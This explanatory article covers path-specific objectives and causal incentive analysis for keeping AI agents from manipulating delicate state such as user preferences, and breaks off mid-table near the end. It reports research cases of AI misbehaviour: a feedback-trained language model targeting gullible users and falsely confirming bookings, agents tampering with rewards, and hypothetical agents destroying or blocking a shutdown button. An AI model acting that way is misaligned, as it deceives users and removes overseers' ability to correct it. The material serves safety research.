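# Path-specific objectives: training agents not to use delicate parts of the world as a means

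## Preference manipulation, delicate state and incentives to control

A path-specific objective trains an artificial agent so that it gets no reward for changing certain parts of the world, even when changing them would help with its task. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for things that are hard for designers to put a value on and easily damaged by deliberate influence. Their main example is the preferences of people who use a content recommender, a system that picks the next video or article on a platform.

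Suppose such a recommender earns one unit of reward for every click. It can get more clicks by learning what its users like and showing them that, or by showing them things that narrow their tastes, which makes their clicks easier to predict. Training favors both strategies. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a simplified example. A user prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender, which knows the preference, can offer comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that fits the preference and also anything addictive. A recommender that always fits the preference gets the full reward, but so does one that always serves the addictive item, so the reward doesn't favor the helpful policy. If tastes can also shift over time, manipulation may earn more reward, because the recommender can get more clicks from a user with predictable tastes.

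### Why a better reward is hard to write

Fixing this by changing the reward would require the designer to specify which preferences users ought to have. Penalizing any change in preferences would be simpler but wrong, since people's tastes change anyway, and someone who discovers jazz through a recommender hasn't been harmed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and identifies the problem as large or rapid shifts driven by the system. Even that weaker standard requires some account of how the person would have developed without the system's influence, and the right account varies with culture and stage of life.

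Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't prevent manipulation either. The click reward already leaves them out, but tomorrow's clicks depend on tomorrow's preferences, which depend in part on what the recommender shows today. A policy can therefore get more clicks later by changing the user's preferences now.

The argument depends on recommendations being able to change people's tastes, and some laboratory evidence supports this. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated songs from 1 to 9 after a system signaled that they would like or dislike them. The signals shifted the ratings, and a "dislike" signal lowered them more when the listener trusted the system. These shifts are in the expected direction, but they don't show a lasting change in taste.

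### What language models learn from user feedback

Chatbots raise the same problem when developers train them on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, it told customers that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error.

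The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy setting gullible. Even when just 2% were gullible, the model learned to pick them out from hints in their background descriptions, and it behaved properly with almost everyone else. To reduce the harm, they tried mixing safety data into the training, which barely helped, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped more, but in some settings a subtler kind of manipulation remained.

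No real person took part in that experiment, and the model is old and weak by 2026 standards. Later evidence partly addresses these limits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, reports on models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up or keep talking. The team found these predictors too easy to game to use directly as a reward. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor favors flattery. Users often skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the predictor also favors long answers over questions. The team now uses the predictions only to help rank candidate responses. Flattery is much milder than what Williams and colleagues saw, but here the signal came from real users.

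Training can make a model more likely to tell people what they already believe, even when the training doesn't use user feedback. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by about 11 points on prompts that stated one of the user's beliefs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors personalized models but concedes that a system with a detailed picture of one person's values could gradually shift those values in commercially or politically useful directions.

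It is hard to test a finished model for manipulation. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios, among them bargaining, debate and sales. Their rankings of the models by how often each manipulated barely correlated between tasks (the average rank correlation across five of the tasks was 0.055). The most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales. Zaman and colleagues varied prompts, stakes and difficulty but did no training, so their results don't show where the behavior comes from. The results do suggest that a clean result on one test is little evidence of a clean result on another. Williams and colleagues similarly found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. None of the later studies repeats the 2024 experiment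 with real users and a current model, so it remains unclear how often targeted manipulation arises in practice. But if tests are this unreliable, there is a case for working on what training rewards.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to control things like preferences, rather than find the right reward for them. They split the state of the environment (everything about it that can change) into a delicate part and a robust part. Delicate state is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. Robust state is the rest, which the agent may use and influence to get reward. For a recommender, users' preferences are delicate, but their loyalty to the platform can count as robust, on the view that there is nothing wrong with winning it through good service.

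A state can be subtle for several reasons, only some of which come from ignorance about what is good. Political opinions are subtle because there may be no proper ranking of them, or because it would be unethical for a company to build one into a machine. Farquhar and colleagues call this case "not ordered". In the "vague" case, a ranking exists but nobody trusts the designers to write it as a formula. For instance, most people would agree that some changes in a reader's taste over a year are improvements, but few would want to defend an equation for them. Reward modeling, which trains a separate model to predict human judgments, directly addresses vagueness.

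The other three cases arise even when the designers know exactly what they want. A reward can be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the hardware or code that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also disable the penalty for altering it. A reward can be illegal, as when a trading agent would earn more by deliberately moving an asset's market price, which may count as market manipulation. Designers may also have structural reasons to keep something out of the reward. If a second agent relies on a measure of the first agent's performance, the measure is more useful when the first agent isn't trying to raise it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the way a legal system may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

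Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects of actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues use a puzzle box as an example of something both manipulable and stable. It opens easily for someone who presses the right spots in the right way, but stays shut if a person fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security. A program that makes the user type out a full command before it deletes a repository protects against accidents but not attackers, whereas a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit systems like the first, which withstand accidents but not attacks.

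Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and face influences that pull in many directions. Their recommender experiment gives reason to doubt that preferences are similarly stable. A single example of ordinary behavior leading to a bad outcome shows that a system is unstable, but they know of no comparable way to prove that one is stable.

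### Causal influence diagrams

All this depends on a distinction between deliberate influence and side effects, which is awkward to apply to software. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent influences something deliberately if it has an incentive to control that thing and does influence it. They use causal influence diagrams to determine when an agent has such an incentive.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows run from causes to their direct effects without forming a loop. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent maximizes), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable at the start of the arrow before it acts.

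The smallest useful diagram for a recommender has four nodes. The action A is the choice of feed. It affects the robust state S, such as the number of visits the user makes next week, and the delicate state Z, the user's tastes. S and Z both affect the reward R, the number of clicks. So there are two paths from action to reward, A → S → R and A → Z → R.

The graph shows what affects what but not by how much. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its parents and random noise. Many models can share one graph. A model is complete once it also has a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose A from what it observes.

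In a made-up model for the four-node graph, a varied feed brings the user back 10 times next week and leaves their tastes broad. A repetitive feed brings them back 8 times but narrows their tastes. Users with broad tastes click on half of their visits, and users with narrow tastes click on 90% of them. The varied feed therefore earns 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks, and the repetitive feed earns 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. The optimal policy is to show the repetitive feed, and its whole advantage comes from narrowing the user's tastes.

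Isolating that effect requires interventions. An intervention on a variable replaces its function with a fixed value. Variables downstream respond to the change, and those upstream stay the same. For example, if an outside force kept this user's tastes broad, the repetitive feed would earn 8 × 0.5 = 4 clicks. These 4 clicks are a potential response, which is the value a variable takes under an intervention.

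Potential responses can also be nested, so that one hypothetical supplies the value for another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who might put a lecture online, which would affect test results both directly and by changing attendance. The nested response is how students would do on the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. It captures only the effect of going online that occurs through attendance. In the recommender model, $R_{Z_a}$ is the number of clicks when tastes are as they would have been under action $a$, while visits still follow from the action the agent actually took.

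### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when influencing that variable is a means by which its decision affects its utility. The formal definition comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021), which Everitt and Carey wrote with others. Take a model with a single decision A and total utility $U$, and let $o$ stand for what the agent observes when it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ in that context if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there exists an alternative decision $a$ such that

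$$E_{\pi^*}(U_{X_a} \mid o) \neq E_{\pi^*}(U \mid o).$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left-hand side is the utility it expects if it still acts optimally but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $a$. In the recommender model, the right-hand side is 7.2. If $a$ is the varied feed and $X$ is the user's tastes, the left-hand side is 8 × 0.5 = 4. The two sides differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over tastes. It also has one over visits (10 × 0.9 = 9, against 7.2), which the designer does not object to.

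The words "there exists an alternative decision" come from the 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues, which called the notion a "control incentive". The 2021 definition gives the inequality without stating which decisions it must hold for, and Farquhar and colleagues restate it in the same form. A reader could therefore take the inequality to apply to every decision. No variable would then qualify, because the two sides are equal for the decision an optimal policy takes. Here that decision is the repetitive feed, and both sides are 7.2.

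Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain the same idea by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other through every other route. If the copy confined to $X$ affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

Often nobody knows the numbers, but the graph alone can show whether an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* proves that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on Z if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through Z. The path is necessary because, if no path leads from A to Z, the decision cannot affect Z, and if no path leads from Z to R, changing Z does not affect the reward. In either case, the two sides of the inequality are equal in every model with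 that graph.

In the positive half of the result, "admits" means only that at least one model with that graph has the incentive, which the proof shows by constructing one. Other models with the same graph may lack it. Suppose that users with narrow tastes also click on half of their visits. The graph still has its arrow from Z to R, but tastes no longer affect the number of clicks. The varied feed then does better, by 5 to 4, and the incentive over tastes is gone. So although a missing path rules out the incentive, when a path is present we have to examine the particular model to find out whether the incentive exists. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

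The criterion also separates means from side effects. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. There is a path from the fire to Bob's payoff through the insurance money but none through the car, so the loss of the car is a side effect, though it still harms Alice. Ward and colleagues define when an agent intends an outcome, and prove that intention in this sense has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a broader term, "impact incentive", for an agent's tendency to influence something either as a means or as a side effect.

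A real recommender makes a long series of decisions, but the criterion covers only one. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply it to several. An analyst can treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, but then can't tell which choice an incentive belongs to. Or the analyst can look at one decision at a time and assume the others follow a fixed policy, which is less realistic because policies adapt. Farquhar and colleagues also assume a fixed policy for later actions when they evaluate an action, namely the one the agent currently expects to use.

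By the criterion, cutting either the arrow from A to Z or the arrow from Z to R would remove the incentive in the four-node diagram. A designer can't remove either arrow in the world itself, because what people see will keep affecting their tastes, and their tastes will keep affecting what they click. But the designer chooses how to compute the score that training maximizes, and a path-specific objective cuts the path in that computation.

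## How a path-specific objective is defined and computed

To cut a path in a computation, a designer has to choose what replaces the agent's influence along the cut arrow. Pearl worked out an answer in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) while studying causation in medicine and discrimination law.

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. To find out what the drug does by itself, a researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin, or could hold each patient at the dose they would have taken without the drug. The two methods can give different results. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated, and the drug might work for that patient only alongside aspirin. The drug then does nothing at the patient's untreated dose, which is zero, but works at any fixed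 dose above zero. Pearl calls the effect measured at the untreated dose the natural direct effect. It matters to a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches.

### Path-specific effects

Pearl extends this idea to any set of paths. The analyst chooses which arrows to keep and compares a new action $x$ with a default action $x^*$. A variable receives its parent's current value along a kept arrow, and the value the parent would have had under $x^*$ along a cut arrow. The path-specific effect is the difference between the outcome in this modified model and the outcome under $x^*$.

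Pearl's example has three equations, given here in different letters and without the noise terms:

$$v = f_V(x), \qquad w = f_W(v, x), \qquad y = f_Y(v, w).$$

To isolate the effect that travels along $X \to V \to W \to Y$, he leaves the first equation alone and changes the other two to

$$w = f_W(v, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(v^*, w), \qquad \text{where } v^* = f_V(x^*).$$

$V$ now has two values at once, the new one for $W$ and the default one for $Y$. Fixing $V$ at a single value couldn't produce this, so Pearl's definition switches arrows on and off instead of fixing variables.

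In the recommender model from the previous section, we take the varied feed as the default and cut the arrow from the feed to the user's tastes. The repetitive feed then earns 4 clicks, against 5 for the default, so its path-specific effect is 4 − 5 = −1. Its total effect, which includes the change in tastes, is 7.2 − 5 = 2.2. Training on the path-specific effect instead of the total effect therefore changes the favored feed from the repetitive one to the varied one.

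### The delicate MDP and Proposition 1

A real recommender acts many times, so Farquhar and colleagues apply Pearl's definition to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent observes the current state, acts, and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a delicate MDP, the state at time $t$ has two parts, the robust state $S_t$ and the delicate state $Z_t$. Both parts and the action $A_t$ can influence the reward and both parts of the next state.

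For a decision at time $t$, the designer deletes the arrows from each action to the next delicate state ($A \to Z$) and from each robust state to the next delicate state ($S \to Z$), from that step onward. If the designer deleted only the $A \to Z$ arrows, the action could still affect $Z$ through $S$. For example, a feed that brings people back more often exposes them to more content, and the extra exposure changes their tastes. The arrows out of $Z$ stay, so tastes still affect clicks and visits, the agent still responds to them, and current tastes still influence later ones.

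The path-specific objective for an action $a$ is its $G'$-specific effect on the total return $U$, relative to a default action $\bar a$. Here $G'$ is the graph that remains, and $\pi$ is the fixed policy that later actions are assumed to follow. Proposition 1 in the paper puts this objective in a form that a designer can compute.

By Pearl's definition, the objective is the return under $a$ in the modified model minus the return under $\bar a$ in the modified model. In the first term, no path leads from the action to $Z$, so every delicate variable takes the value it would have had under $\bar a$, which the paper writes as $Z_{\bar a}$. In the second term the action is the default, so every cut arrow carries the value it would have carried anyway, and the modified model gives the same return as the original. For a given draw $\epsilon$ of the random noise, the objective is therefore

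$$U_{\pi, Z_{\bar a}, a}(\epsilon) - U_{\pi, \bar a}(\epsilon).$$

The second term is the same for every candidate action, so it can't affect which action scores best, and the designer can drop it. The objective is then the ordinary return under the candidate action, computed as if the delicate state had evolved under the default. In the recommender model, the designer would compare scores of 4 and 5 instead of effects of −1 and 0.

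A policy that is optimal for this objective is also optimal for ordinary return in the cut graph, which contains no directed path from the agent's action to $Z$. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive over $Z$, by the graphical criterion from the previous section. The policy may still change $Z$ as a side effect.

### From the definition to a training procedure

In practice the designer would proceed roughly as follows.

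1. Decide which variables are delicate and treat the rest as robust.
2. Choose a baseline, meaning the policy, rule or fixed value that stands in for the agent's influence on the delicate state.
3. Starting from the current state, simulate how the delicate state would evolve under that baseline. This gives the natural distribution.
4. Score each candidate action by simulating the return with the delicate state held to those values, while the robust state responds to the action as usual.
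5. Train the policy toward the actions with the best scores, and repeat from the state that follows.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for the second step.

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state $n$ steps ahead | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A draw from $p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$, its distribution under a default policy $\bar\pi$ | A trustworthy default policy and a good simulation of the whole system |
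| State baseline | A draw from $\hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$, a rule for how it tends to evolve | Knowledge of how the delicate state usually changes |
| Fixed state | Its current value, $z_t$ | A record of the current value, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), illustrates it with a recommender. A model predicts what preferences the user would have after seeing safe content. The agent is then rewarded by how much a user with those preferences would approve of the content it actually shows.

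The baselines give different results when users' tastes change independently of the agent. Suppose that interest in football rises every four years around the World Cup. With a fixed state, the agent plans the whole month for a user whose interest never rises. A state baseline built from earlier tournaments would include the rise. A policy baseline would also include it if the simulator models the tournament, along with any effect the default feed has on the user. The default policy therefore has to be trustworthy, because if the default feed would turn people into football fanatics, the agent would be rewarded for serving fanatics.

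Whatever the baseline, the imputed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose a designer estimated the user's "natural" tastes by showing the user the candidate feed for a week and recording what they liked afterward. The repetitive feed would then narrow the estimated tastes and score 7.2, against 5 for the varied feed. The agent would again have an incentive to narrow the user's tastes, because its action would affect the reward through them. In the extreme case, where the designer draws the delicate state from its actual dynamics under the agent's own policy, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

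The imputed value also shouldn't depend on the policy being trained. If it did, the scores would shift every time the policy changed, and the standard proofs that training converges would no longer apply. This is a reason to use a separate default policy for the whole simulation of $Z$. If the default replaced only the first action, the agent's later actions would still affect the imputed values.

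### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, who proposes related safety mechanisms in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), gives an example of how the objective affects a sequence of recommendations. A recommender chooses five posts, and each post ends with a link to the next. A user who doesn't click the link leaves the site. Users click through to a cat post with probability 0.5 and to a first panda post with probability 0.4. But reading the first panda post changes their opinion of pandas, and from then on they always click on panda posts.

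With five cat posts, the user reaches the first with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.25, and so on, so the expected number of clicks is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

With five panda posts, the user either leaves at once or clicks on all five, so the expected number of clicks is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. An agent that maximizes that number shows the panda posts.

Now treat the user's opinion of pandas as delicate and hold it at its current value. Every panda post then has a click probability of 0.4, including the ones after the first, and the panda sequence scores

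$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66.$$

Cats still score 0.97, because the change of opinion did not affect clicks on them. The agent shows cats, and the platform loses about one click per user.

The agent still shows pandas when they score well enough with the user's opinion frozen. For a user who already loves pandas, the current value of the delicate state is a click probability of 1, so the panda sequence scores 5 and the agent shows it. If new users clicked on panda posts with probability 0.6, pandas would score about 1.38 even with opinions frozen. The agent would then show them, and the users' opinions would change anyway.

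### Barging

Farquhar and colleagues built a small environment in which the delicate state is a person's position. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always gets the agent there, but the ice cream has melted by then, so the reward is 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can clear the way by pushing the person into a river, which earns no reward by itself.

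Ordinary training produces an agent that barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. To measure how bad this is, the paper uses an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives −1. A designer could train on the oracle return in an environment this simple, but the example represents cases where nobody can specify that penalty.

A fixed-state baseline scores the agent's plans as if the person stayed on the path. The short path earns nothing, whether or not the agent barges first, and the long path earns 1. So the agent takes the long path and gets a return of 1 on both the ordinary and the oracle measure.

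The objective contains no penalty for barging, so barging and then taking the long path would also score 1 if later rewards counted in full. A small discount on later rewards, or a small penalty per step, breaks the tie in favor of going straight to the long path.

If the person is already in the river, the current value of the delicate state is "river", so the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it. This depends on updating the fixed value at each decision. An agent that always scored paths using the person's starting position would keep taking the long path after the short one opened.

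To show this flexibility, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident. After an accident, it took the short path on its next deliberate move. They report an average ordinary return of 1.43 and an average oracle return of 0.9. An agent that never used the short path would have had a lower oracle return, because the same accidents would have reduced its return and it would have gained nothing from them. They think designers often want an agent to use the short path after such an accident. But if the environment had an action for rescuing the person from the river, the objective would likewise give no reward for the change in the person's position.

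### Why experiments are not enough

Computing the objective was easy in both examples because somebody had written down the rules of the environment. With real users, the designer would have to estimate the objective from data, and when there is more than one step, even data from perfect experiments can't determine it.

The one-step case is manageable. If the noise terms of the different variables are independent, the expected score of an action is

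$$\sum_z E(R \mid a, z)\, P(z \mid \bar a).$$

An experimenter can estimate both factors by randomly assigning users to the default or the candidate feed, then measuring how tastes turn out in the default group and how often people with given tastes click in the candidate group. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, credit Pearl with the insight that independent noise makes the natural direct effect identifiable, meaning that the data uniquely determine its value.

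Pearl also noted that the effect in his three-equation example is not identifiable even with independent noise, and left open which path-specific effects are. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed that experiments can't identify the effect if a kept path leads from the action to some other node, and both a kept path and a cut path lead from that node to the outcome. If the graph has no such node and the noise terms are independent, experiments can identify the effect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call such a node a "recanting witness", because it behaves along one path as if the agent had taken the new action and along another as if it had taken the default.

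Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it needs two values: the one it would have with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the one it would have without AZT for its effect through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

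In the delicate MDP, the next robust state $S_1$ is a recanting witness because the action affects it and it affects later rewards both directly, along kept arrows, and through the cut arrow to $Z_2$. Farquhar and colleagues state the criterion with a stray negation, which makes the effect unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such node. Avin and colleagues prove that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is one, and a later paper, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), restates the condition the same way. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, since Farquhar and colleagues give $S_1$ as an example of a node that makes the effect unidentifiable.

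The proof by Avin and colleagues uses two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give different path-specific effects. To apply their numbers to a recommender, suppose the default feed brings back two-thirds of users tomorrow and a candidate feed brings back one-third. In one population, the users who return for the candidate are exactly those who would not have returned for the default. In another, they would all have returned for the default too. No experiment can tell these populations apart, because each user gets only one of the two feeds.

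Now suppose that coming back tomorrow gives a user a taste for news, and that the following day, each user who came back and has that taste clicks once. To score the candidate feed, the designer uses each user's visits under the candidate and their tastes under the default. In the first population, nobody both returns under the candidate and acquires the taste under the default, so the score is 0. In the second, a third of users do both, so the score is 1/3.

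Computing the score requires a further assumption. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) studies a related quantity, the part of an action's effect that travels through other agents, and finds that it is not identifiable in general either. The paper recovers identifiability for a counterfactual version by assuming noise monotonicity. Roughly, the random factors rank the possible outcomes in the same order whatever the agent does. In the news example, users who are more inclined than others to return under one feed would also be more inclined to return under the other. That rules out the first population, so the score is 1/3. The experiments can't show whether real users are like this.

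A simulator solves this problem because, unlike an experiment on people, it can run the same user twice with the same random draws, once under the default feed and once under the candidate. The designer can then combine visits from one run with tastes from the other. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues propose computing the objective in simulation. The designer can compute the scores even if part of the delicate state is hidden from the agent, as long as the designer knows that part.

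But the simulator's answer to this question is an assumption. Two simulators could both match every experiment on a platform's users, yet one could score a feed at 0 and the other could score the same feed at 1/3. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to change users' tastes, as long as the imputed values don't depend on the agent's action. An agent trained with a poor simulator would therefore gain nothing by changing its users' tastes, but it might choose feeds that suit the simulated users rather than the real ones.

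## Other methods that cut or penalize the same causal paths

Six years before the paper on path-specific objectives, Chris Olah suggested that an agent could maximize a quantity while ignoring any effect its actions have on that quantity through one chosen channel. Jessica Taylor formalized this in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Her formula differs from a path-specific objective mainly in that it takes its baseline from the agent's own behavior.

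### Ignoring a channel

Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel, $C$ the outcome and $U$ the utility. The agent chooses a distribution $d$ over actions rather than a single action. To score an alternative distribution $d'$, Taylor draws one action from each. The action from $d$ determines the channel, and the action from $d'$ determines everything else:

$$v_d(d') = E[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

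Here "do" marks an intervention. The distribution $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ scores higher than $d$ itself.

In Taylor's example, the channel is a shutdown button. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes unless somebody presses the button, in which case it gets utility for shutting down.

| Action | Does anyone press the button? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
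|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | Yes, the agent | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Make 10 paperclips | Yes, the humans | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximizer compares what each action really brings about, which is 0, 5, 0 and 9, and destroys the button.

Let $p$ be the probability that someone presses the button when the agent acts according to $d$. Under Taylor's rule, the four actions score $10p$, $5p$, $10(1-p)$ and $9(1-p)$. If $p$ is above one half, action 1 is best, but an agent that always shuts down has $p = 0$. If $p$ is below one half, action 3 is best, but an agent that always makes 10 paperclips has $p = 1$. The only consistent value is $p = 1/2$. Actions 1 and 3 then score 5 each, while actions 2 and 4 score 2.5 and 4.5, so the agent takes action 1 half the time and action 3 the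 other half.

The agent no longer presses or destroys the button, as intended. But its real utility is 0 either way, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down and the humans press it when it makes paperclips. A solution of this kind always exists, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, but finding one is like solving for a Nash equilibrium.

A baseline that doesn't depend on the current policy avoids the search. If the designer computes $p$ from a default policy of shutting down immediately, then $p = 0$ and the agent makes 10 paperclips. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, proposes a separate distribution of this kind. A commenter on the reply objects that the agent may then have false beliefs about the channel. If nobody ever presses the button under the default policy, the agent will be sure that nobody is going to press it and won't check.

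A path-specific objective limits this problem by starting again from the actual state at each decision. With a fixed-state baseline, once the humans have pressed the button, the agent plans with the button pressed. In a ten-step version of the game, Taylor looked for a rule that would stop the agent making more paperclips after a press, but couldn't find a reflectively stable one, meaning one that the agent would have no reason to replace.

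Another comment shows why the formula has to intervene on the channel. Suppose an agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to press the button if it loses. If the designer merely conditions on the button being unpressed, the plan scores very well, because the button stays unpressed only when the ticket wins. Taylor's formula instead forces the button to stay unpressed, which doesn't change the odds of winning.

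### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues interpret several other proposals as path-specific objectives with different baselines. The simplest is the frozen preference model in *Agent Incentives*. The designer learns a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and uses the frozen copy to reward the recommender. The user's preferences are the delicate state, and the baseline is a fixed state.

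Current-reward-function optimization removes the incentive for reward tampering, where an agent alters the mechanism that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the reward function as part of the world that the agent might change, which makes it the delicate state. The agent evaluates every future state with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function.

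Their counterfactual reward has the same delicate state but a policy baseline, so it uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a default policy. It differs from the frozen version when people revise the reward function while the agent is working. The frozen version leaves future revisions out of the agent's plans, whereas the counterfactual version includes those that people would have made under the default policy. Both versions assume that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, but a user's preferences clearly do.

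In decoupled approval, the delicate state is again the mechanism that produces the feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes back. With ordinary approval training, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time gets an average bonus of 5 on every question it asks. Its scores then average 6 for questions about working and 5 for questions about tampering, so training favors work.

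In the 2022 paper's terms, this is a policy baseline whose default policy is the agent's own, sampled afresh, so it breaks the rule that the baseline shouldn't depend on the current policy. This does no harm here because Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering shifts all scores by the same amount. The bonus changes as the policy changes, but working stays one point ahead. They prove that under this assumption the average training update is the same as without tampering. In Taylor's game, by contrast, a change in the channel changes which action is best.

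Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D environment, using a computed approval signal in place of a human. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents did the task well without tampering. But the method's assumption fits a recommender badly. If seeing panda posts makes a user approve of panda posts in particular, a policy that often shows them raises the approval scores it receives for queries about panda posts.

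### Counterfactual planning

Holtman proposed a similar construction, the counterfactual planner, a year before the 2022 paper, which doesn't cite it. The planner builds a model of the world that is deliberately wrong in one respect, finds the best action in that model, and takes the same action in the real world.

In one of Holtman's examples, people can send an agent a new reward function through an input terminal. The agent starts with a function that counts paperclips. In its first step, it can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ per step. If it models the terminal accurately, it types in the new function. Holtman redraws the model so that every later reward depends on the terminal's current signal. Typing then produces no reward in the first step and doesn't increase later rewards, so the agent makes paperclips. This amounts to a fixed-state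 baseline with the terminal's signal as the delicate state. If people do send a new function, the agent plans with it from then on.

The general method is to find every path that runs from a decision through the chosen variable to a utility node, then delete or reroute arrows until no such path remains. This can go too far, since deleting all the utility nodes would also make the agent indifferent but would leave it useless.

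The cut can also leave other incentives in place. It covers the terminal's signal but not the terminal itself, which the agent might melt down for paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap nearby. A similar agent with a stop button has no direct reason to prevent its use. But if the agent could get more paperclips by threatening people, it might first block access to the button to make the threats work better.

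### Penalties on change

The methods so far try to make an agent indifferent to part of the world, while others give it a reason to leave that part alone. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their approach with two papers of the second kind, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Systems* (2020) and Krakovna and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020). In the simplest design, the agent loses reward in proportion to how far the state has moved from a reference state.

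*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) penalizes a recommender for shifting the preferences of simulated users, and scores its recommendations against three sets of preferences. The results below are from training and evaluation that both used the users' true simulated preferences.

| Tastes used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
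|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
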